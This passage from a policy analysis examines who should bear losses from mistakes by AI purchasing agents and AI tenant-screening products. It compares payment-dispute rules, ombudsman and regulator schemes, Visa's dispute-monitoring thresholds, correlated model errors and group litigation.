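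Her better claim is against the platform, for breaking its contract or exceeding her instructions. Goodwin says this would be decided case by case under general legal principles, depending on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In its harder example, a connecting flight meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned the connection time, but she presumably wanted a trip she could complete.

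### Authorisation in the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the form she agreed with her payment provider. She can consent to a series of payments in advance. If Ana lived in the EU and approved the ticket with a fingerprint, her bank would have strong evidence of consent.

EU rules on online payments normally require a security check that ties a customer's approval to the amount and the payee. Visa says that every payment in its 2026 European agent programme met these requirements and was linked to a verified user's "explicit instruction". If Ana approved a $420 payment to an airline, the legally required check would prove only that she approved the amount and the airline, not the date of the flight.

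The Directive lets a customer reclaim some authorised payments that the seller initiates, if she didn't agree to the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. That might help if Ana had set no limit and the agent had bought a $3,000 seat, but it doesn't help with a $420 ticket for the wrong day. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases doesn't help either, because it doesn't cover air tickets.

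On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with an article on agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Chargeflow, consumers would choose, on first using an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only those that met limits they set, or none. An agent's provider would have to disclose any payment it received for proposing a deal and get the consumer's confirmation. The proposal doesn't specify who pays for a mistake, and the Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

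### The UK Treasury's consultation

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 use the same test of consent, so a British bank would probably treat Ana's flight as authorised. In a consultation on these regulations, opened on 14 July 2026, the Treasury accepted that the existing rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI", Pinsent Masons reports. HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation* says that the framework must support payments by agents while managing the risks to consumers and businesses.

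The consultation closed on 6 October. That month, Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026) reported that nothing had yet changed for firms. The Treasury proposes to move technical requirements into the financial regulator's rules but keep core consumer protections in legislation, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026). A new right to a refund for agents' mistakes would therefore probably need legislation.

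A British customer has a reasonable claim against a platform that she pays. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must provide a service with reasonable care and skill, and can't use its terms to exclude that duty. Ana would argue that a careful travel agent who knew about the wedding would have asked which Friday she meant.

### Should the user bear the loss?

Ana chose to use an agent, gave it an ambiguous instruction and benefited from not having to search for flights. If she had clicked on the wrong date herself, she would have borne the loss. Making users bear such losses also discourages false claims, and Visa's rule on responsibility supports the same outcome.

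But Ana can't inspect or improve the agent, and the platform decides when it stops to ask a question. She should bear the loss if she approved a short, clear screen that showed the date and that the ticket was non-refundable, but not if the screen showed only "Chicago flight, $420". Even a clear screen won't prevent every error.

### Should the airline?

Merchants already bear most losses from disputed online sales and can include the cost in their prices. An airline may also be able to resell Ana's seat, so a refund could cost it much less than $420.

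The airline, however, did what it was asked and had no way of knowing about the wedding. It would also have less evidence than usual, because an agent's order comes from the platform's servers, so the device and browsing records that merchants use to answer fraud claims don't identify the customer. Since October 2026 Visa has let merchants rely on a customer's earlier purchases from other merchants as well as their own, according to Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments*. Those purchases may help to prove that Ana uses the agent, but not that she wanted 11 June.

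Losing disputes also exposes merchants to scrutiny from Visa and Mastercard, which monitor those with high dispute rates. A small travel company might respond by refusing bookings from AI agents. Large merchants can negotiate for the platform to cover losses from disputes, but Goodwin expects smaller ones to have less bargaining power. A more modest duty would suit the airline better, such as letting customers cancel an agent's booking within a few hours.

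### Should the card issuer?

The issuer has money, already handles Ana's complaints and can spread losses over millions of customers. It also bears many losses from stolen cards, and a customer might not care whether a thief or a program caused the wrong charge.

The practical objection is that a bank can see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). A bank that can't tell good agents from bad ones might block them all. Goodwin already suggests that banks could limit their exposure by restricting agents' use of their cards. American Express reduces the problem by requiring agents to be registered and to send it the customer's instructions.

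The issuer could still be the right firm to pay Ana first if it could then recover the money from the platform. The chargeback system doesn't allow this, because the issuer's claim goes to the airline's bank. Visa, which can already disqualify registered platforms, could change this by adding a code for agent errors and requiring the platforms to answer those claims.

### Should the agent platform?

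According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney argued at a November 2026 conference panel that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney reasoned that the platform has the record of the conversation and can change the product to prevent the same mistake.

Suppose a platform makes a million bookings a year and gets one in 500 wrong, losing an average of $420 each time. The losses come to $840,000. Suppose reading the date and refund terms back to the user before paying would cost 10 cents per booking and halve the errors. The platform would spend $100,000 to prevent $420,000 of losses. If it had to cover those losses, it would have a clear reason to add the step. If users or airlines covered them, it would gain only from having more satisfied customers.

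These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. Chargeflow found no public figure for how often people dispute agents' purchases, and Fortune (2026) described adoption as relatively limited in April.

Platforms can object that a request like "find me a nice hotel" has no correct answer, and that some users would claim an error whenever they changed their minds. The duty should therefore cover only mistakes that the conversation can show, such as a wrong date, place or number of passengers. Since platforms have the messages, they could quickly disprove false claims. Where a request is ambiguous, the platform should lose if it neither asked the user to clarify nor showed them its interpretation before paying. Under that rule, Ana's platform would bear the $420 cost.

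The platform may blame the model's developer, whose standard terms usually don't guarantee accuracy. Ana shouldn't have to wait while they settle that dispute. A small platform might also run out of money, so a network could require a deposit from each platform it registers, as acquirers do from risky shops.

If Ana runs a free AI agent on her own computer, there may be no platform to reimburse her. She would then bear the loss herself unless the developer had made her a specific promise or her card company covered it.

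## Running a shared scheme and correcting repeated errors

Reason codes, deadlines and ruling fees work only if someone writes the rules, admits the firms that must follow them and decides the disputes those firms can't settle. Visa does this for card payments, but nobody has the authority to do it for the three firms in Ana's case.

A shared scheme could also find out how many other people the same product has wrongly refused, which Ana has no way of knowing.

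### Four kinds of operator

A private network, a regulator, an ombudsman or a group of certified dispute bodies could run such a scheme. Each already handles disputes somewhere:

| Operator | Example | Caseload | Speed | Cost of a case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private network | Visa | 106 million disputes in 2025 | Usually weeks, or about five months with a ruling | $600 for the bank that loses a ruling | Visa moves the money |
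| Regulator | US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | 88,531 new complaints in the year to September 2024 | About ten months for an investigation | Free for the worker | Almost $700 million for about 21,000 people |
| Ombudsman | UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Over 220,000 cases resolved in 2025/26 | Almost half within three months | Usually £650 for the firm, free for the customer | 30% in the customer's favour |
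| Certified bodies | Appeals Centre Europe | More than 1,500 decisions by its first report, in 2025 | 90 days, or 180 for very complex cases | €95 for the platform, €5 for the user | Over three-quarters against the platform, none binding |

A dispute about a $100 lamp is much simpler than a discrimination case, so the figures don't rank the four.

Card networks resolve disputes the quickest. Morriss and Korosec (2005), in *Private Dispute Resolution in the Card Context*, attribute this to strict deadlines, financial incentives to produce documents, and staff who need no legal training. For comparison, they cite a fixed price of $6,000, two and a half times Ana's loss, for a lawyer to assess a small court case and file the first complaint.

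The EEOC enforces the federal laws against workplace discrimination. It can demand records that a worker couldn't obtain, but it can't order a private employer to pay. If an employer won't settle, the agency has to sue, and it filed only a little over 100 lawsuits that year. A regulator like this is useful against a large employer with a harmful policy, but it would give priority to few cases of Ana's size.

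### The Financial Ombudsman Service

The ombudsman comes closest to what Ana needs. UK law requires every authorised bank, lender and insurer to be covered by the ombudsman, so customers don't have to check whether a firm has joined. A customer complains to the firm first, which usually has eight weeks to reply. The ombudsman then decides what is fair and reasonable. The decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court.

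The service received more than 305,000 complaints in 2024/25 and resolved 227,253 (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2025). It has been getting faster, and from April to June 2026 it closed 51% of cases within three months of starting an investigation, up from 46% a year earlier (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). With the eight weeks added, Ana could still wait about five months, and an ombudsman could get her the $2,400 but not the flat.

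Firms pay the Financial Ombudsman Service £650 for each case after the first three in a year, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules*. They owe a fee even when they win, so a firm that has used its three free cases saves money by paying a £300 claim that has no merit. The same allowance in a shared AI scheme would protect a landlord with two flats from this pressure to settle.

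Since April 2025, companies that bring complaints to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service for customers have also paid £250 a case after the first ten. The service received 47,300 complaints from October to December that year, down from 68,400 a year before (City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*). The fee can't explain the whole fall, because the financial regulator had also paused complaints about car loans. Credit Connect reports that the share of cases withdrawn or abandoned fell from nearly a third to 19%, which is consistent with the fee discouraging weak claims. A tenancy scheme might need a similar fee if companies began disputing accurate eviction records in bulk, as credit-repair companies do with debts.

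### Certified bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets a user challenge a social media platform's decision, such as removing a post, before a body she chooses from those that national regulators have certified. A platform that loses pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

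Appeals Centre Europe, which the Irish regulator certified in 2024, received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first months, but about two-thirds fell outside its remit. Some of the decisions behind its high rate of rulings against platforms were defaults, which the Centre issues when a platform doesn't send it the disputed content. These don't show that the platform was wrong about the post.

Platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith, but they don't have to carry out the decisions. This is a serious weakness for someone like Ana, who needs money. If users choose which body hears their case, a body that earns a fee per case has a reason to attract them, perhaps by finding in their favour. Letting the firms choose would reverse the bias. A tenancy scheme could avoid both biases by assigning cases to the certified bodies at random.

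### Levitin's criticism of card networks

A private network would be the fastest option, but law professor Adam Levitin argues in *Private Disordering* (2011) that such networks don't write their loss rules in everyone's interest. In a fair bargain, each fraud loss would fall on whoever could prevent it at the lowest cost. Levitin argues that no such bargain exists because millions of shops and cardholders can't negotiate with one another. Instead, the network writes the rules, and losses often fall on the party least able to leave, even if it can do little to prevent them.

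Levitin points out that almost identical card systems have different loss rules and security standards in different countries. He concludes that at least some of those rules must be worse than they could be.

Cooper and Zywicki (2017) argue in *A Chip Off the Old Block* that the best precautions depend on local conditions, particularly on how cheap and reliable telephone connections are, because a shop with a good connection can have the issuer check each payment. On their account, the United States had good reasons for adopting chip cards late, and differences between countries' rules don't show that anyone has made a mistake.

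They also defend the liability shift for chip cards. A new terminal cost a shop roughly $500 to $1,000. Suppose one shop loses $100 a year to counterfeit cards and another loses $5,000. Requiring both to buy a terminal would waste the first shop's money. Under a liability shift, the first shop can accept the small risk and the second will buy the terminal, and the network doesn't need to know each shop's losses.

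*Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* makes a more general defence, arguing that shops and consumers use cards voluntarily and have alternatives, and that political pressure makes government rules unlikely to do better. It adds that no single party can prevent fraud most cheaply, so someone has to coordinate all the parties, and a public body outside the system probably lacks the information to do it.

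The two sides disagree mainly about whether shops have a real choice. Cooper and Zywicki assume that, "to a first approximation", the network acts as a planner would who cared about everyone in the system. That is reasonable if unhappy shops can leave, but Levitin denies that they can. The long fight over card fees supports Levitin, because merchants who could easily stop taking cards would have had little reason to fight for so long. A judge approved a settlement between merchants and the two big networks in June 2026, after two decades, and retailers' lobbyists objected within hours (Adams (2026), in *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants*).

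The networks' defence is even weaker for AI decisions. Even a network that maximised its value to members would care about cardholders, because they can switch banks. Ana can't switch screening companies, because the landlord chooses the product and Ana isn't a customer of any firm behind it.

Levitin suggests that regulators set up a body to coordinate card security that gives every affected group a voice, and enforce competition law against the networks' limits on merchants' pricing. He doesn't propose abolishing private rules, and he defends the federal caps on cardholders' losses. Burge makes a similar division in the *Hastings Law Journal*, with private rules for running a payment system and public law for protecting its users from oppression, fraud and mistakes.

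That division would suit a tenancy scheme. A statute would fix Ana's rights and the deadlines, and an ombudsman would decide her claim. The firms could write the rules that govern only themselves, such as the format of a log file or the fee for a ruling on a dispute between them. Tenants' groups should still have seats on the rule-making body, because the log format can determine whether anyone can trace an error.

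### What would make developers join

A developer has little reason to join a scheme voluntarily. In the earlier example, the developer earns $50,000 a year from Ana's integrator, or 10 cents a report. Losing a $600 ruling would cost it the income from 6,000 reports. It could avoid the problem by banning tenant screening in its terms of supply, though some integrators would probably ignore the ban.

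Compulsory membership works when the law can easily reach the firm. In England, a landlord who takes a deposit must protect it in one of three government-approved schemes, which offer free adjudication when the tenancy ends. A landlord who doesn't can owe the tenant up to three times the deposit. The same approach would work for property managers and integrators, but not for a developer abroad or for a group of volunteers who publish a model for anyone to download.

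It would be simpler to require the integrator to join and to make it answer for any developer that hasn't. An integrator could pass on the cost of a misread court paper through the scheme if the model's developer were a member, but would otherwise bear that cost itself. Integrators would then prefer members' models or demand a discount from other developers. The integrator's position would resemble the acquirer's in card payments.

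The developer would still need to benefit from membership. Suppose answering complaints and retesting models costs it $200,000 a year. That is four times what Ana's integrator pays, but only 4% of the $5 million the developer would earn from 100 such integrators. The scheme could also limit each member's liability to its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the developer could owe Ana the whole $2,400 if the other two firms closed.

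### Errors that single complaints miss

Some errors don't show up in any one case. Suppose a tenant-screening product passes 50% of applicants from one ethnic group and 35% of equally reliable applicants from another. Each rejected person sees only a low score. A landlord with 20 applicants from each group would expect to accept 10 and 7, a gap that could easily arise by chance. With 2,000 from each group, the expected numbers would be 1,000 and 700, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. Only the integrator, or a developer supplying several integrators, handles enough applications to tell such a gap from chance.

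Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, warn that individual complaints may not deal with this kind of harm unless someone combines them. They also suggest that firms study patterns of complaints to find a model's blind spots. Their proposed scorecard rates how easily people can challenge an AI system, and one of its eight measures is whether the system changes in response to complaints. But the score relies on firms' own questionnaire answers, so a firm could score well while its errors continued.

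### One model and many refusals

Sharing a model can also concentrate errors on the same people. Suppose 10,000 reliable tenants each apply to four landlords, and each landlord's screening wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| | Four unrelated products | One shared product that always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Tenants whom all four landlords refuse | About 1 | 1,000 |

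An audit of any one landlord would find a 10% error rate in both cases, so auditors would have to follow the same tenants from one landlord to the next to see the difference.

Real products fall between these extremes. In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that models trained on the same standard fairness datasets were more likely to fail the same individuals. For *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues tested commercial text, image and speech systems on 11 datasets. In each area, some people got a wrong result from every system available. Improvements to one company's system mostly helped people whom a competitor's system already handled correctly.

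Buying from different developers only partly protects against repeated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has three wrong answers, choosing among them at random would produce a match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also made similar errors even when they came from different companies. The study also had models screen CVs, and its simulated job market showed effects like those that theory predicts.

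None of this measures how often real landlords or employers repeat one another's mistakes. A test question has a right answer, whereas an employer may reject a good candidate because it has only one vacancy. Sharing an algorithm can also help some applicants. In a theoretical model by Peng and Garg, *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), more applicants get their first choice when every employer uses the same algorithm, because an applicant whom one employer rates highly does well with all of them. In the same model, employers choose less suitable people overall, and applicants who depend on having many chances can lose out. Derek Mobley was rejected more than 100 times after applying through Workday, which would fit this pattern, but no court has decided whether Workday's software caused the rejections.

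Ana's problem is simpler, because the error is in her file. Every landlord who buys the integrator's report on her will see the eviction. If the integrator bought the court records from a data company, competing products may show it too, whichever model they use. Correcting the source matters more for her than having landlords use different models.

### How Visa acts on totals

Card networks don't wait for a pattern to reach court. Visa counts disputes every month and charges firms that have too many, in a programme called the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program. The formula that Visa (2025) published covers payments made without the physical card being present, which are mostly online:

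Ratio = (payments reported as fraud + disputes) ÷ settled payments

Suppose an online shop in the US has 100,000 settled Visa payments in a month. Customers' banks report 700 of them as fraud and file 900 disputes. The ratio of fraud reports and disputes to settled payments is 1,600 ÷ 100,000, or 1.6%.

In most of the world, Visa treats a merchant as "excessive" if its ratio is at least 1.5% and its fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 in the month. Until 1 April 2026 the ratio limit in the US, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific was 2.2%, so the shop would have been below it in March, but it now exceeds both limits. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a support page from the payment processor Checkout.com, puts the fee at $8 for each dispute or fraud report. The shop's bill would be $12,800, though Visa charges nothing for a first breach in 12 months.

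Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs* explains that a payment counts twice in the total if the customer's bank reports it as fraud and then disputes it. If 500 of the shop's 900 disputes were about payments already reported as fraud, the total would cover only 1,100 separate payments.

Disputes count even if the shop wins them. Stripe says this is because waiting for every outcome would take months and the networks care more about preventing disputes than about who wins. Visa's chief risk officer, Fabara (2025), explains in *New security program refresh takes aim at payments fraud* that Visa decided to count complaints unrelated to fraud as well, to give merchants more reason to review everything from product quality to marketing.

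Visa does not count disputes that a merchant resolves through its early-settlement tools. If the shop had refunded 200 customers that way, its total would have fallen to 1,400 and its ratio to 1.4%, below both limits. These refunds help the customers, but they also let a shop improve its ratio without correcting what went wrong.

Acquirers have limits of their own, based on all their merchants together:

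| Acquirer's ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 0.4% to 0.5% | Early warning, no fee |
| 0.5% to 0.7% | $4 for each dispute or fraud report |
| 0.7% or more | $8 for each, but only for merchants whose own ratio is at least 0.5% |

The early-warning band comes from PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026). The acquirer pays for its merchants' failures, so it has a reason to intervene before a merchant reaches 1.5%.

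Mastercard's programme for merchants with too many chargebacks increases its fines over time. A merchant with at least 100 chargebacks in a month and a chargeback rate of at least 1.5% pays nothing in the first month and $1,000 in the second. By the nineteenth month it pays $100,000, or $200,000 if it has at least 300 chargebacks and a rate of 3%. It leaves the programme after three months in a row below the limit. Stripe can ask a merchant for a plan and timetable to reduce its disputes, and a merchant that doesn't improve in time could lose the ability to accept cards.

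Minimum counts protect small shops from fines for a few unlucky months, but they can also keep bad shops from being caught. A shop with 200 disputes on 2,000 payments has a dispute ratio of 10%, yet it stays below Visa's minimum count of 1,500. Since October 2026, Visa has run a separate programme in Asia-Pacific to find risky merchants soon after they open. The programme combines several signals, and Visa doesn't publish its limits, which makes them harder to evade but leaves honest merchants unsure what they have to do.

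### Sending complaint counts upstream

A tenancy scheme couldn't copy Visa's numbers. Suppose one in five of the integrator's 500,000 annual reports leads to a refusal, and 1,000 of those 100,000 refusals are wrong. If 12% of the wrongly refused tenants complain, the integrator receives ten complaints a month from about 8,333 refusals, or 0.12%. Even if every wrongly refused tenant complained, the ratio would be only 1%. The integrator would never reach a 1.5% limit, although its errors cost tenants $2.4 million a year.

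A lower limit would help, but the most useful information is where the complaints come from. Suppose seven of the ten concern court papers from one county that supplies only 5% of the integrator's reports. If errors were spread evenly, the chance of seeing seven or more would be about 1 in 12 million. Ten complaints are enough to locate the fault, whereas a property manager who hears from one tenant a year could not see the pattern.

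The procedure might work like this:

1. The firm that receives a complaint records its reason code, the product, the model version and the court that supplied the record.
2. The integrator checks the court record within two business days and marks the complaint as confirmed or rejected.
3. Each month the integrator sends its totals to the scheme's operator. If its logs trace confirmed errors to the model, it sends those cases to the developer.
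4. The operator adds up the totals for every integrator that uses the same model.
5. If the rate exceeds the limit, or errors cluster as in the example, the firm at fault has ten days to send a plan and 30 days to correct the problem.
6. Until then, a person must compare every eviction from that county with the court record before the integrator reports it.

The temporary check in the last step would cost the integrator about $10,400 a month if one in ten of the county's roughly 2,080 monthly reports shows an eviction and each check costs $50. By comparison, seven complaints imply about 58 wrong refusals, which cost tenants roughly $140,000.

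Visa counts every dispute, but this scheme would count only confirmed errors, so false complaints wouldn't affect the total. Checking a date of birth takes days, so the operator wouldn't have to wait months for an outcome. Because the integrator would decide which complaints count against it, the operator should re-examine a random sample of rejected complaints and a sample of refusals that nobody complained about. Without the second sample, a firm could lower its total by making its complaints page hard to find.

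Firms might also split their complaint totals by using several names. Visa identifies a merchant partly by the name on customers' card statements, so one business can count as several accounts. An integrator that sold the same product under three names could likewise spread its complaints across three totals. The scheme's operator can prevent this by counting complaints by model version and owner as well as by brand.

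### Who retests the model and tells the others affected

If the developer's model drops dates of birth, the developer has to correct it and test it on papers from that county, including the ones it misread. The integrator must then retest the finished product, because a correction for one county can introduce errors elsewhere and the developer can't see how the product matches names. The integrator must also retest the product if it changes models. To check for suspected bias, the integrator has to compare results between groups of applicants, since the developer doesn't have their applications.

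Neither firm should choose its own test papers. The operator could draw them at random and keep the correct answers. If the corrected model reads 1,500 papers without a mistake, the operator can be about 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 1 in 500. A model that fails would stay under the human check.

The correction doesn't help tenants already refused. At a 12% complaint rate, 880 of the 1,000 wrongly refused tenants never complain, and their losses come to $2.1 million. The integrator is the only firm that can find them, because it knows which reports contained evictions from the affected county. It should recheck those records, write to the tenants with a claim form and tell every landlord who received a false report. The developer should tell its other integrators about the error so they can search their own files.

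EU law requires firms to correct some errors and tell others about them. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a firm that corrects someone's data must tell everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw or disable it and inform the deployers. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act, that duty starts in December 2027. Neither article requires the firm to look for and compensate other people affected by the same kind of error.

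Regulators can order that kind of search. Many British car buyers complained that lenders had paid dealers commissions without properly disclosing them. *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026) reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service received 76,200 complaints about car hire purchase in 2024/25 and 37,700 the next year. The ombudsman linked a sharp fall in late 2025 to the financial regulator's pause on complaints and its plan for a redress scheme. The plan, published in October 2025, covered about 14 million loans and put the compensation at roughly £8.2 billion. At 76,200 cases a year, the ombudsman would need more than 180 years to hear a complaint about each loan.

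### Group claims and regulators' actions

Where no shared scheme exists, people harmed by repeated errors have to rely on group lawsuits and regulators. A shared product can make a group claim easier. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class action for about 1.5 million women because local managers had made the decisions and nothing tied those decisions together. Job applicants scored by the same software under the same rules can point to a common cause, unless each employer changed the settings.

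*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is close to Ana's situation. TransUnion sold a product that compared people's first and last names with a US government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and it flagged thousands of people who shared a name with someone on the list. The Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members, those whose false alerts had gone to businesses, could sue for damages over the inaccurate files. Ana would be in that group because the landlord received her report. Someone with the same false eviction on file who hadn't yet applied for a flat would have to wait until it did harm before suing for damages.

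The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows $100 to $1,000 per person for a wilful violation without proof of loss, so tenants would not have to show that they would have got the flat. A class of 1,000 could recover between $100,000 and $1 million, plus any punitive damages. Their losses in the example are $2.4 million, and legal fees would come out of the award. Some applicants would also have waived the right to join a class action in the terms of an online application, and US courts generally enforce such waivers.

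In the EU, a 2020 directive on representative actions lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of a group under a list of laws that includes the GDPR, so nobody in the group has to fund the case alone. Such an organisation would still face the question of who along the chain has to answer the challenge, which Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024) raise in *From Stem to Stern*, a research workshop proposal.

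Regulators can act on a single complaint that reveals a rule applied to everyone. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, had programmed its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. An applicant had noticed the problem after submitting two applications that differed only in date of birth and getting an interview only for the one with the later date. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 applicants. In July 2025 the lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and test its models for unfair effects, to settle claims that its AI underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

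But regulators' priorities can change. In April 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to stop prioritizing disparate-impact cases, which don't require proof of intent to discriminate. That September the EEOC told its staff to close those still pending. Workers can still bring such cases privately, but they have to find the evidence themselves.

A tenancy scheme's monthly error totals would be a good starting point for regulators and private lawyers. But if a court could use the totals as proof of fault, integrators would have a reason to record fewer errors. A rule-maker could publish the totals for each product and allow courts to use them only to show when a firm knew about a fault. An integrator that corrected the fault promptly would then have little to fear from recording it, while one that ignored it for months would have its own records used as evidence against it.
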